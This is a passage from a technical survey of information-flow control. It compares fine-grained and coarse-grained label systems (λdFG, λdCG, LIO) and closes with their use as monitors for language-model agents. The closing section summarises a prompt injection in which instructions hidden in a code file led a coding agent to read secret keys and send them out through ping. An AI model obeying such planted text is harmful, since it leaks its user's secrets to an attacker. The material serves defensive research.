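        s′ ← unlabel s
        return (not s′))
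  r := p
```

In the translation, the inner block returns `false@H`, and the pattern turns it into the pair `(H@H, false@H)@L`. The pair's outermost label is L because the program builds the pair after the block has finished. Binding the pair to `t` therefore taints the rest of the program with L, which changes nothing, and the write succeeds, as it does in λdCG.

References need `taint` when the program creates them:

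```
fg(new e)  =  let x = fg(e) in
              new(taint(fst(x), snd(x)))
```

λdFG labels a new reference by its contents, and its more precise tracking may have given those a lower label than the explicit one that λdCG uses. The `taint` raises the contents to the explicit label first, so the cell ends up in the right memory.

In the 2019 conference version by Vassena and colleagues, the translation of assignment takes the content out of the pair and writes it. That is enough when a reference's label is fixed, since a write can't change that label. The monograph's translation adds a `taint` because a reference with a changeable label takes on the label of its new contents.

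### A result with a public part inside

Even with `taint` in place, the two languages don't produce perfectly matching results. Vassena and colleagues demonstrate this with a λdCG program that raises its current label to H without opening anything and then returns its input `x`:

```
do
  taint(H)
  return x
```

In λdCG, `taint` takes only a label, because the current label stays raised afterwards. If `x` is `true` and the program starts with current label L, it returns `true` and ends with current label H.

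The labels inside `true` matter here, because in λdFG both the tagged value and the empty value inside it have labels. The translated input is therefore `inl(()@L)@L`. The translated program is:

```
let y = taint(H, ()) in
taint(labelOf(y), x)
```

1. The first `taint` evaluates the empty value under H, so `y` is `()@H`. The program-counter label then returns to L.
2. `labelOf(y)` returns `H@H`, and the second `taint` raises the program-counter label to H.
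3. The program looks up `x` under H. The variable rule raises the outermost label and leaves the inner one alone, so the result is `inl(()@L)@H`.

Now compare this with a direct translation of λdCG's answer. The λdCG run ended with `true` in scope at H, and fg(true, H) labels every part H:

| | Outer label | Inner label |
|---|---|---|
| result of running the translated program | H | L |
| translation of the original result | H | H |

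The label L on the empty value is harmless because a program can reach that value only by inspecting the tag around it, which is labeled H. The matching branch then runs under H, where looking up the empty value gives `()@H`. But the theorem for the opposite translation required the final value to be exactly cg(v), and an equally strict theorem here would be false.

### Comparing values across the two languages

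Vassena and colleagues instead define a relation between values of the two languages that tolerates extra precision. Write v ∼ w at pc when the λdFG value v represents the λdCG value w in a computation whose current label is pc. These are the main rules:

```
any value        r@ℓ ∼ w at pc                if  ℓ ⊑ pc

and r ∼ w at pc

empty value      () ∼ () at pc                always

tagged value     inl(v) ∼ inl(w) at pc        if  v ∼ w at pc

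pair             (v₁, v₂) ∼ (w₁, w₂) at pc    if  v₁ ∼ w₁ at pc

and v₂ ∼ w₂ at pc

labelled value   (ℓ@ℓ, v) ∼ Labeled ℓ w at pc

if  v ∼ w at ℓ
```

The first rule treats the current label as an upper bound. λdCG guarantees only that unlabelled data is no more sensitive than the current label, so any λdFG label that can flow to the current label is allowed. In the example, both `inl(()@L)@H` and `inl(()@H)@H` represent `true` at H because all their labels can flow to H.

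For a labelled value, the bound is the explicit label ℓ instead of pc, so `(H@H, true@H)@L` represents `Labeled H true` even when pc is L. The label stored in the pair must match ℓ exactly because programs can inspect it.

Two functions are related if the λdFG code is the translation of the λdCG code and the variables stored with them are related one by one. Suspended actions follow the same rule. Related references must point to the same cell of the same memory, and the contents of a memory with label ℓ must be related at ℓ.

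### The preservation theorem

The theorem covers a well-typed λdCG action e that starts with the current label pc:

> If θ ⊢ ⟨Σ, pc, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, pc′, v⟩ in λdCG,
> then fg(θ, pc), pc ⊢ ⟨fg(Σ), fg(e)⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ″, r@pc′⟩ in λdFG
> for some r and Σ″ with r ∼ v at pc′ and Σ″ ∼ Σ′.

If the original action finishes, so does its translation, and the translation's final value and memory represent those of the original. This relation alone would allow an outermost label below pc′, the final current label, but the theorem requires exactly pc′. The translation therefore loses no information about how far the current label rose. The theorem does not cover runs that λdCG stops.

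To prove this, Vassena and colleagues first show that pure code behaves the same in both languages. If every label in scope can flow to the program-counter label pc, a translated pure expression returns a result with exactly the label pc and leaves memory unchanged. An `if` in pure code can't raise pc, because its condition already has that label.

For actions, the proof goes through the λdCG rules one at a time. In the case of bind, suppose the first action raises the current label from pc to pc′. By assumption, its translation returns a related value with the label pc′. The `taint` then starts the second translated action under pc ⊔ pc′, which equals pc′ because the current label never falls. Both languages therefore start the second action with the same label, so the assumption applies to it too. Without `taint`, λdFG would start it at pc and the argument would fail.

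The older variables were related to their originals at pc, and they must also be related at pc′ for the second action. They are, because any label that can flow to pc can also flow to pc′. But those variables may still have the label L when the newest one has the label H, so the proof has to allow any related collection of variables at each step, including collections that the translation would never produce.

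### Recovering noninterference

Vassena and colleagues use this translation to prove noninterference for λdCG. The argument begins like the one for the opposite direction, with the two languages swapped. λdFG's noninterference theorem shows that a public observer can't distinguish the final memories or results of the two translated runs.

It remains to show that the observer can't distinguish the original λdCG runs. Their memories follow from the relation. For the results, there are two cases:

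- If the λdFG results are secret, their outermost labels are too. Those labels equal the final current labels in λdCG, so both original runs ended in a secret scope, where λdCG's definition of equivalence ignores the values.
- If the λdFG results are public, they have the same label, and so both original runs ended with the same current label. The relation then carries the equivalence of the λdFG values back to the λdCG values.

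The second case is more complicated when the result is a function, because λdCG counts two public functions as equivalent only if their code is the same, and different λdCG programs can have the same translation. For example, a labelled empty value and a plain pair of a label and an empty value both translate to values of type `Label × unit`. The Agda proofs prevent this by putting a marker around the pairs and functions that represent labelled values and actions.

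### Writing with few labels

Vassena and colleagues suggest that developers using a fine-grained system could write some of their code in the coarse-grained style and compile it with this translation, so they wouldn't have to label every input by hand. For example, if only the income and account number are secret in a loan application with forty fields, the programmer wraps those two in explicit labels, and the translation gives the other thirty-eight the program-counter label in force when the code starts.

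The compiled code behaves like the coarse-grained original. Once it reads the applicant's income, its program-counter label rises to H and it can't write to a public log until it finishes, unless the programmer has put the read in a `toLabeled` block. But the higher label doesn't carry over to hand-written fine-grained code that calls the compiled code. When the call returns, λdFG restores the caller's program-counter label and leaves the H label on the result, so the caller can write to the log straight away.

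## What the equivalence assumes, and the matching result for type systems

Each translation depends on one operation in its target language. λdCG needs `toLabeled` to bring the current label back down, and λdFG needs `taint` to keep the program-counter label up. Vassena and colleagues consider both requirements modest. Most coarse-grained systems already have some way to limit how far a raised label spreads, such as event processes or gates. `taint` is less common, and Breeze, which otherwise resembles λdFG, lacks it. But adding it to an existing fine-grained system is simple and safe.

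The result does not cover some coarse-grained systems. In Rotenberg's processor from the 1970s, the process label only rises. A single process there could not open `s` and then write to `r`, so the old belief was correct for such a system.

### Runs that the original monitor stops

Both theorems apply only to runs that finish in the source language. If λdFG stops a program, the theorem does not establish whether λdCG also stops its translation. Secrets are still safe, because λdCG's noninterference theorem covers every λdCG program, including translations. As long as the inputs keep their labels, even a faulty translator could not produce a program that leaks secrets into the public results of finished runs.

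The gap matters more to a developer who uses failed checks to find bugs, because a check that fails in the original might not fail in the translation. This seems unlikely because the rules for writes match so closely, but neither theorem rules it out.

Two pieces of source code may behave identically in every source program, yet their translations might behave differently when linked with hand-written code in the target language. A translation that never allows this is fully abstract, so programmers could freely link its output with hand-written code. Rajani and Garg leave open whether their translations between type systems are fully abstract.

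### Termination and threads

Both calculi are sequential, and their security theorems ignore leaks through termination. This affects the comparison itself. Take a variant of the two-line program:

```
let t = (if s then loop forever else ()) in r := p
```

λdFG performs the write only if `s` is false, and so does the translation, because the `if` has its own `toLabeled` block. Hand-written `toLabeled` blocks in LIO have the same leak, and opening `s` without a block prevents it. Some of the strictness that makes coarse-grained systems look imprecise therefore prevents real leaks, which termination-insensitive noninterference does not count.

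Threads make such leaks practical to exploit, as the attacks on LIO showed. Vassena and colleagues do not model threads, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the two designs. With one `toLabeled` block per expression, an attacker could exploit every secret condition followed by a public write. A multithreaded λdFG would have the same weakness even without translation, because it restores the program-counter label after every secret branch.

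Concurrent LIO closes the opening by replacing `toLabeled` with `lFork` and `lWait`. Simply substituting these in the translation would not work, however. Suppose `s` is true and `q` is another public input:

```
let t = (if s then !r else p) in r := q
```

In λdFG, `t` gets the old contents of `r` before the program overwrites them. If the translation ran the `if` in a new thread, the write might happen first, and `t` would get `q`. Waiting for the thread would restore the order, but it would also raise the current label to H, and the write would fail. A translator could copy `r` before starting the thread, but it would have to determine which cells the thread might read, and the fixed pattern for `if` does not contain that information.

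An equivalence for concurrent systems would therefore need a different translation or a weaker theorem. Rajani and Garg expect their result to extend to termination-sensitive noninterference, but only after substantial changes. The type systems, for example, would have to track whether a computation might never finish.

### The older version of toLabeled

λdCG uses LIO's older `toLabeled`, while the released library requires a block's label in advance. This limits the suggestion by Vassena and colleagues that developers could run translated programs on LIO. Take a write to a secret reference `h`, where `x` has the label H and `y` has the top-secret label T:

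```
h := (if s then x else y)
```

If `s` is true, λdFG gives the new contents the label H, and the write succeeds. A translator for the released LIO would have to name a label that covers both branches, so the contents would get the label T even when `s` is true, and the write would fail. The translator would also have to know the labels of `x` and `y` beforehand or name the highest label in the lattice. The theorem thus applies to LIO's older interface, and a direct adaptation to the released one would lose precision.

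The older interface has its own drawback, because `labelOf` raises the current label. Vassena and colleagues cite an objection by Xiang and Chong, who developed Co-Inflow, that inspecting a label can therefore taint the rest of a program unpredictably. This is less of a problem in translated code, because every `labelOf` runs inside its own block.

### Features missing from both calculi

Neither calculus has clearance. A fine-grained program doesn't need it, so its translation could run in LIO with the clearance set so high that it never blocks anything. But an LIO program may rely on `unlabel` failing above a certain label, and λdFG would need a similar limit on its program-counter label to reproduce that failure.

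Both calculi also lack declassification, so the theorems do not cover a password checker that reveals whether a guess was right. One could add matching declassification operations to both and try to show that translation preserves results. But Vassena and colleagues also use noninterference to check that labels keep their meaning in translation, and a program that declassifies data violates noninterference by design. Rajani and Garg describe the same question as unresolved for type systems.

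Vassena and colleagues expect less difficulty with exceptions and files. Their proofs do not include exceptions, but they believe the equivalence would still hold with them, because LIO and several fine-grained languages already let programs recover from failed checks in similar ways. Files are simpler because both kinds of system usually give each file one fixed label.

### References whose labels can change

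The monograph's extended proofs also cover references whose labels change with their contents. Let ℓ be the cell's old label, ℓ₁ the label of the reference as a value, and ℓ₂ the label of the new contents:

| | Check before the write | New label of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| λdFG | ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ | ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ |
| λdCG | cur ⊑ ℓ | cur ⊔ ℓ₂ |

Both checks are versions of the no-sensitive-upgrade check. An unwrapped reference in λdCG has no label of its own, so the monitor uses the current label. The two checks agree in a translated program because the code opens the wrapped reference just before the write, which raises the current label to exactly ℓ₁.

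*On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) adds changeable labels to LIO by another method. Its example is a web application's log. If the log has label L, a request handler that has read sensitive data can't write an error message to it. If the log has the highest label from the start, every handler can write to it, but a handler that reads it can't then send anything over the public network. Ideally, the log's label would rise only when the log needs to hold something sensitive.

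In their design, each reference has two labels. The first protects the contents and can change. The second protects the first label, and LIO permanently sets it to the current label when the program creates the reference. The `upgrade` operation raises the first label, but only if the current label can flow to the second. A handler must therefore upgrade a log created at L before opening any secrets.

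To spare programmers this step, Buiras and colleagues offer a version that upgrades every available reference just before the current label rises, so that the program can still write to it. But label creep now affects the references, which stay upgraded even after a `toLabeled` block restores the current label. Untrusted code inside a block could therefore make all of its caller's references too sensitive to read. The `withRefs` operation prevents this by limiting which references a computation can use.

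Buiras and colleagues then show that LIO's existing fixed-label references can do the same job. A changeable reference becomes an outer reference that points to an inner one:

```
before the upgrade    outer (label L)  →  inner (label L)      →  contents
after the upgrade     outer (label L)  →  new inner (label H)  →  same contents
```

The labels of the outer and inner references never change. To upgrade, the program creates a new inner reference with a higher label, copies the contents into it without opening them, and stores the new reference in the outer one. Storing it is an ordinary LIO write, which requires the current label to flow to L, so LIO's usual check on writes also stops unsafe upgrades. Buiras and colleagues prove that the rewritten program behaves like the original, and they derive noninterference for the extended system from LIO's earlier theorems.

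Vassena and colleagues take this as a sign that changeable labels may add no fundamental power to coarse-grained systems. However, they point out that the rewriting is not local in Felleisen's sense. Each operation has a fixed replacement, but the translator has to look in memory for the fixed label that an existing reference needs. Their own translations don't depend on memory in this way.

The two designs also accept different programs. Suppose a program creates a reference at L whose contents have the label H, raises its current label to H, and then tries to store a top-secret (T) value. In λdCG the check is H ⊑ H, so the write succeeds and the cell's label becomes T. In the design by Buiras and colleagues, the program must first upgrade the reference, which requires H ⊑ L and fails. However, a program that starts at L can inspect the reference's label in that design and stay at L, whereas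 in λdCG the inspection raises the current label to the label inspected. The two versions of `toLabeled` involve a similar tradeoff. According to Vassena and colleagues, Kozyri and others generalized the idea in 2019 to chains of labels of any length, in which each label protects the one before it.

### The same question for type systems

Research on granularity began with type systems, which check a program's labels before it runs. Rajani and three co-authors started comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained type systems in 2017. Rajani and Garg then proved that two such systems, FG and CG, are equally expressive, and this work inspired the later translations between λdFG and λdCG.

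FG is a fine-grained type system that labels every type. For example, `(bool^H × bool^L)^L` is the type of a public pair with one secret boolean and one public boolean. The type checker also tracks a program-counter label. Because the branch taken isn't known before the program runs, the checker rejects `if s then r := true else ()`, whereas λdFG stops the program only when `s` is true.

CG is coarse-grained. Rajani and Garg adapted it from HLIO, a Haskell system that checks some labels before the program runs and others during the run. Ordinary values in CG need no labels, but each action has a type of the form `C ℓ₁ ℓ₂ τ`. The action returns a τ, writes only to places at or above ℓ₁, and opens only data at or below ℓ₂. With only L and H in the lattice, the steps of the two-line program have these types:

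| Action | Type | Lowest label it may write to | Highest label it may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unlabel s` | `C H H bool` | H | H |
| `toLabeled (unlabel s)` | `C H L (Labeled H bool)` | H | L |
| `r := p`, with `p` wrapped in L | `C L L unit` | L | L |

When one action follows another, CG requires that any data the first has unlabeled can flow to every location the second may write. Running `unlabel s` before `r := p` would require H ⊑ L, which is false, so the program doesn't compile. With `toLabeled`, the condition is L ⊑ L, and the program compiles.

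To translate FG into CG, Rajani and Garg turn each expression into an action whose second label is the lowest in the lattice. Some steps, such as calling a function or branching on a value, must open data, which raises that label. A helper built from `toLabeled` brings it back down. This is safe because FG already requires the result of such a step to have a high enough label of its own.

In the other direction, an action becomes a suspended function whose result has the label ℓ₂. This translation doesn't need `taint`, because programs can't inspect labels in a purely static system and the type checker can raise a value's label wherever the types require it.

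### Labels on new values

CG is more flexible than HLIO in how `toLabeled` resets the current label. HLIO treats the two labels in an action's type as the current label at the start and at the end, so its `toLabeled` restores the starting label, as in LIO. CG's `toLabeled` always resets the current label to the lowest label. Inside a secret branch, an HLIO block starts at H and can't return to L.

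This makes FG hard to translate into an HLIO-style system, because FG gives every new value the lowest label, even in a secret branch. Suppose a function `f` accepts only public booleans and writes only to secret places. FG allows this program:

```
if s then f true else ()
```

The constant `true` has the type `bool^L`, as `f` requires. In an HLIO-style system, when a block produces the same constant inside the branch, it labels the constant H, which doesn't match `bool^L`. The translation has to use types that work for many labels instead of a single one. Rajani and Garg found such a translation, but it is complex. They argue that a purely static system doesn't need HLIO's restriction, which CG drops.

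λdCG has the same restriction as HLIO, yet the translation from λdFG into it is simple. Vassena and colleagues explain that λdFG labels a new value with the program-counter label instead of the lowest label. Inside a secret branch, `true` becomes `true@H`, which is the label a λdCG block would give it. The 2017 work had already found that a type system with this rule, called FG⁻, is much easier to translate into the HLIO-style system. By the same reasoning, a fine-grained monitor that gave every constant the lowest label would need a more complicated translation than the one for λdFG.

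### The case for coarse-grained types

Rajani and Garg see merit in preferring coarse-grained type systems, provided they include an operation like `toLabeled`. Such systems usually require fewer annotations because programmers don't have to label every value. Programmers who need fine-grained tracking can still get it through the translation. Each FG construct has its own pattern in CG, so a library could provide these patterns as macros.

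The argument is about which of two type systems to use, and it gives no reason to prefer type systems to run-time monitors. Vassena and colleagues cite earlier results comparing static analyses with dynamic monitors. When labels are fixed, dynamic monitors accept more programs than static analyses do. When labels can change, Russo and Sabelfeld showed in 2010 that a purely static analysis and a purely dynamic monitor can each accept programs that the other rejects.

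## Differences in annotation, implementation, proof and run-time cost

Felleisen's standard of expressiveness does not measure how long a translated program is or how fast it runs. Two equally expressive systems can therefore differ in how much work it takes to write programs for them, implement them and prove them secure, and in how much they slow programs down.

### Labelling inputs and dividing programs

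Every value in a fine-grained system has a label, but programmers only have to label the inputs because the monitor computes the label of each result. For this reason, Vassena and colleagues consider fine-grained systems such as JSFlow suitable for existing applications, which developers can annotate without reorganizing the code.

However, every input needs a correct label. If a programmer labels the public input `p` as H by mistake, the monitor stops the harmless write `r := p`. If the secret input `s` is labeled L, the monitor allows `r := s` and the secret leaks. Noninterference doesn't prevent this leak, because it only protects data labeled H. Cautious programmers may therefore label too much as secret, and an unnecessary H can stop a write in a distant part of the program.

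In a coarse-grained system, one label can often protect everything in a thread that handles sensitive data. LIO programmers can leave `p` and the program's constants unlabelled, but they must still wrap `s`, because only the current label protects an unwrapped secret. A missing label can therefore leak data in LIO too.

The extra work in LIO is dividing the program into scopes. Mistakes here are usually safer than mistakes in labelling. If a programmer forgets a `toLabeled` block, the current label stays at H and a later public write fails, but the secret doesn't leak. But the programmer may not notice the mistake until much later if no test opens a secret and then reaches that write.

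### Letting a compiler track the labels

Co-Inflow, Xiang and Chong's coarse-grained system for Java, moves some of this work to a compiler. It is built around containers, which Chong defines as units that hold both code and data. A container can be as large as a process or as small as a function or a block of code.

According to the code repository *Co InflowPrototype*, the compiler rewrites a program's Java source and inserts calls to Co-Inflow's library. The rewritten program tracks the current label of each container and the labels of objects and their fields. It also wraps and opens labelled values, which LIO programmers have to do by hand. Programmers can add annotations where they want more precise tracking.

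The repository's example program contains the call `alice.setPhoneNum(b1)`, which leaks information from Bob to Alice. The original Java program runs without error, but the rewritten one throws an exception.

Co-Inflow also has a second kind of wrapper, opaque labelled values. The name suggests that programs can't inspect these values' labels, which would fit Xiang and Chong's objection to inspections that raise the current label. It would also prevent leaks like the one in `leakBool`, which depends on reading a block's final label. If the program can't read the label, the system can safely choose it when the block ends, so nobody has to name it in advance.

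Co-Inflow's developers tested it on IFSpec, a collection of small programs with known leaks and non-leaks. Each test comes with a file that lists its sources, where labelled data enters, and its sinks, where data leaves. A script reads the file and inserts the label checks, so nobody has to annotate the code in between. The developers removed the tests that Co-Inflow can't handle, such as those that use reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up and call its own methods by name.

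### Adding control to an existing language

Vassena and colleagues observe that several coarse-grained systems are Haskell libraries that took little effort to write, because Haskell already controls side effects. Fine-grained tracking requires changes throughout a language's implementation, from the parser to the runtime system. *Cocoon* (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which presents a static system for Rust, lists language changes, nonstandard compilers and run-time overhead among the drawbacks of earlier fine-grained systems.

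JavaScript has no equivalent of Haskell's separation between pure code and actions. Heule, Stefan and colleagues (2015), in *IFC Inside*, nevertheless add coarse-grained control to it without changing the JavaScript engine. They divide a program into isolated tasks, each with its own memory and one current label, and check labels only when tasks communicate. These are the main operations:

```
sandbox e        starts e in a new task with the same current label

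setLabel ℓ       requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                 raises cur to ℓ

send i ℓ v       requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                 sends v, labelled ℓ, to task i

recv             returns the oldest message whose label can flow to cur
                 discards messages whose labels cannot
```

Unlike LIO's `unlabel`, `recv` never raises the current label. A task must call `setLabel` before it can receive secret messages. For the two-line program, a programmer could start a second task that raises its label to H, receives `s` and negates it. The first task stays at L and writes `p` to `r`.

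Ordinary JavaScript code inside a task runs without label checks, but tasks must not share memory. If a task at H could write to an object that a task at L can read, the two could communicate without calling `send`. Checking labels on every reference would prevent this, but Heule and colleagues expect the checks to ruin performance because JavaScript programs use references heavily. They isolate the tasks' memory instead.

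Their library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, uses a feature that the V8 engine already provides for browsers. V8 can run several pieces of code in one operating-system thread, each in a separate context with its own portion of memory. Each task gets a context that contains only the standard JavaScript library and the operations above. A trusted main context delivers the messages and allows only strings, so tasks cannot pass each other references. A helper library converts structured data to strings and back.

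Tasks also need access to files and network connections. Giving them Node.js's own functions would bypass the label checks, and wrapping those functions is risky because attackers have escaped from earlier JavaScript sandboxes through such wrappers. A task therefore sends a message to the main context, which performs the operation. The library avoids changes to the interpreter, but someone has to write trusted code for each new kind of input or output and make sure it handles labels correctly.

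The browser system COWL applies the same design to web pages and the frames embedded in them. It changes the browser's layout engine, which displays pages and connects their scripts to the outside world, but leaves the JavaScript engine unchanged. A page can make a network request only if its current label can flow to the label of the remote site.

C is harder because a program can access any memory address and call the operating system directly. Heule and colleagues outline a version in which the processor's memory protection separates the tasks and a trusted layer intercepts their system calls, but they leave building it to future work.

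### Proof effort

Vassena and colleagues report the length of their Agda formalizations, not counting blank lines and comments:

| Part of the formalization | λdFG, fixed labels | λdCG, fixed labels | λdFG, with changeable labels | λdCG, with changeable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluation rules | 137 | 134 | 164 | 162 |
| definition of equivalence (≈) | 143 | 138 | 212 | 217 |
| security proof | 222 | 155 | 409 | 235 |
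| total, including shared code | 965 | 894 | 2,830 | 2,635 |

The definitions are about equally long in the two languages, but the security proof for the fine-grained language is 43% longer than the coarse-grained one when reference labels are fixed, and 74% longer when references can also change label.

Most of the gap comes from the case where two runs start in a public context. With fixed labels, the proof of this case takes 138 lines for λdFG and 81 for λdCG. Every value in λdFG has a label, so the proof has to account for how sensitive each intermediate result is and rule out an implicit flow at each branch. In λdCG, pure code can't write to memory or open a labelled value, so it can't cause an implicit flow. The proof for pure code takes 35 of the 81 lines, and Vassena and colleagues didn't have to change it when they added changeable labels.

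The proof that secret code leaves public memory unchanged is also longer for λdFG, at 51 lines versus 24 for λdCG, because any λdFG expression may write to memory. A few parts are longer for λdCG, such as the final noninterference theorem, which takes 17 lines instead of 9 because λdCG has two sets of rules for running actions and each needs its own proof.

Changeable labels widen the gap because the proof must then match the public cells of two runs whose addresses differ. The public case of the λdFG proof uses two supporting facts about this matching and about valid memories a total of 74 times, while the λdCG proof does so only 4 times.

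These figures compare two formalizations by one team, and λdCG's advantage may come partly from its separation of pure code from actions, which a coarse-grained language doesn't need. The proof method can matter far more than granularity. For example, Algehed, Bernardy and Hriţcu wrote a much shorter proof for their Agda version of LIO.

Heule and colleagues also save effort by proving noninterference once for many languages. Their proof relies on the isolation between tasks and doesn't cover what happens inside a task. It applies to any language whose programs run deterministically and can affect the outside world only through the operations for tasks. A proof for a fine-grained JavaScript monitor, by contrast, has to account for JavaScript's rules.

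The strength of the guarantee depends on how the system schedules tasks. If tasks take turns and the scheduler removes any that get stuck, the system satisfies termination-sensitive noninterference. If each task has to finish before the next one runs, a secret task that loops forever can block a public one, so the system satisfies only termination-insensitive noninterference. The Node.js library runs tasks sequentially in this way.

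The general proof does not model file access or network requests, which depend on the platform. It also omits privileges, which let trusted code declassify data, although both the Node.js library and COWL provide them.

### Run-time cost

The rules of the two designs suggest why coarse-grained tracking should be cheaper. In λdFG, the two-line program `let t = not s in r := p` needs five joins and two label checks:

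| Step in λdFG | Joins | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| look up `s` and branch on it | 2 | 0 |
| call the function that the `let` stands for | 1 | 0 |
| look up `r` and `p` | 2 | 0 |
| write to `r` | 0 | 2 |

The LIO version with a `toLabeled` block needs one join, when it opens `s`, and three checks, two for the block and one for the write (leaving clearance aside). The difference is small here but grows with the amount of computation. If the program had a pure calculation that branched a thousand times in place of the negation, λdFG would need at least a thousand more joins, while LIO would need no extra joins because the whole calculation would run under one current label.

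Heule and colleagues make the same argument for isolated tasks, where the system checks labels only at the boundaries rather than at almost every instruction. They call the resulting overhead small but report no timings. Isolation also adds overhead, since a task has to copy data into a string before sending it and each task needs some memory. Running every task in its own operating-system thread would add too much overhead for a server with many tasks, so the Node.js library uses V8's contexts.

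Porter and colleagues measured overheads of 5% to 56% when they replaced the existing security code in their four applications with Laminar. This range doesn't isolate the overhead of either design, because Laminar combines fine-grained and coarse-grained control. The figures also depend on how slow each application's original security checks were, because the baseline included them.

Measuring JSFlow's slowdown would not isolate the effect of labels, because JSFlow is written in JavaScript and a browser has to run one interpreter on top of another. Co-Inflow's developers also say that their prototype does not focus on performance, and they expect large improvements. To measure the effect of granularity alone, researchers would have to build both kinds of tracking into the same language implementation, with similar care, and run the same applications on each.

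The translations by Vassena and colleagues could help with such a comparison, but their theorems concern results and labels, not running time. Translation follows a fixed pattern for each construct, so it adds a limited number of operations each time an expression runs. The slowdown should therefore stay within a roughly constant factor, though that factor could be large because the patterns create many extra `toLabeled` blocks.

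An optimizing compiler could remove many of these blocks, for example where the code wraps a value and immediately unwraps it. Its developers would then have to show that the optimized code still produces the same results and labels, because the theorem covers only the original patterns.

Translating a coarse-grained program to run on a fine-grained system is unlikely to preserve any speed advantage. The program may behave as though it had one current label, but the monitor still labels every value.

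### Which programs suit each design

A fine-grained system is most useful for existing code that mixes data of different sensitivities throughout, provided that someone has already built a monitor for the code's language. For example, JSFlow could follow users' figures through the loan calculators that Hedin and colleagues examined, even though the websites' programmers had not divided their scripts into scopes.

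Coarse-grained systems better suit programs that already have clear boundaries, such as a server that handles each request separately or a web page with frames from several companies. They are also easier to adopt when developers can't change the language implementation. In λChair, for instance, plugins can use ordinary Haskell libraries for pure computation, and the site's developers need scopes only where a plugin or request handler opens protected data.

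In LIO, the amount of annotation work depends less on how many secrets a program handles than on how many places in the code use them. Suppose a payroll program loops over ten thousand salaries, each with its own label, and prepares a payslip for each employee. The programmer can put one `toLabeled` block inside the loop to keep every salary separate. But if hundreds of functions each combine salaries with public data, the programmer may need a block in every one of them, and a fine-grained system would save a lot of work.

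## One label for a language model's whole context

In a payroll program, a programmer can find the lines that combine salaries with public data and put a scope around them. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text, called its context, and produces more text. It has no such lines, because all of the context goes through the same arithmetic, whoever wrote it.

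An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The context starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model also receives a list of tools, which are functions such as reading emails or sending a message. It replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

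The model only writes requests for tool calls, and the surrounding program carries them out. A monitor can therefore check each request before the tool runs, just as LIO checks each write.

### Prompt injection as an integrity problem

Tool results often contain text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them to the attacker through `ping`, a network command it could run without the user's approval.

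The keys leaked because untrusted text had first gained control of a command, an integrity failure. The label T means trusted and U means untrusted, with T ⊑ U. The attacker's text is labeled U, and a command should depend only on data labeled T.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies for tool calls. Their integrity policy allows a call with real consequences only if the call and its arguments have the label T. Their confidentiality policy allows a call to send data only to people who may read that data. The confidentiality policy alone would not stop an injected instruction from triggering a call, but it would limit what the attacker could learn.

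### Why the output gets every label

To apply either policy, the monitor needs a label for the request the model has just written. A fine-grained monitor for an ordinary programming language works out the label from the language's rules, which specify the inputs to each operation. Those rules don't help with a model. It produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any token in the context may influence any token of the output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) identify this in *GIF* as the reason labels spread so quickly in agents.

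The safe choice is to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. This join is the context label. In the basic agent that Costa and colleagues describe, it changes whenever a message arrives:

> new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the message

Everything the model writes next, including the name of any tool it requests and every argument, gets the context label. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call and on any data the tool read. For example, if the agent searches the web for a phrase from an untrusted email, the search results are labeled untrusted even when they come from a trusted site.

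This rule often overstates the influence of particular inputs but never understates it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as the default. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it is all that a designer can currently assume. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps a label even when the model appears to have ignored the data that carried it.

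### The context label and LIO's current label

The context label works much like LIO's current label, which also rises as the computation reads data and limits where it may write. For the basic agent, this comparison is an inference from the two designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) connects the two directly by running agents inside LIO.

In the ELBA system, the model answers each prompt with a Haskell program. The type checker rejects the program if it uses ordinary Haskell actions instead of LIO's. Otherwise, the program runs and can call the model again with a prompt that includes what it has just read. LIO's current label covers that prompt too. After the program downloads a page from an untrusted site, LIO blocks its writes to places that require trusted data.

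The basic agent gives the programmer less control than LIO does. An LIO program can pass a labelled value around without reading it, but the agent loop puts every tool result straight into the context, which amounts to calling `unlabel` on each one. Once the text is in the context, the agent can't put a `toLabeled` block around the part of the model that reads it.

The guarantees also differ. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent passes to a tool but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Their confidentiality policy checks a call's arguments, so the mere fact that a call was made could still reveal something, even if it had no arguments. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially ban public writes after any read of a secret, as LIO does within a scope.

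Noninterference is still possible for agents. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a termination-insensitive version for a small formal language that includes model calls. Their version is probabilistic because a model can give different replies to the same context.

### An invitation the monitor refuses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the three latest emails and then invite Dana to lunch. The user supplies Dana's address and the exact text of the invitation. Two of the emails are from colleagues and are labeled T. The third is from someone outside the company and is labeled U. Sending an invitation has real consequences, so the integrity policy requires the label T.

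(The task adapts one from Costa and colleagues, in which the assistant forwards the emails themselves.)

| Step | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the agent starts with its instructions and the user's request | T | T |
| the model requests `read_emails` | T | T |
| the tool returns the colleagues' two emails | T | T |
| the tool returns the outsider's email | U | U |
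| the model requests `send_invitation` | U | U |

The last step requires U ⊑ T, which is false, so the monitor blocks the invitation. It does this even though the recipient and the text both came from the user and the outsider's email may have been a harmless newsletter. The invitation fails for the same reason as the write `r := p` in LIO.

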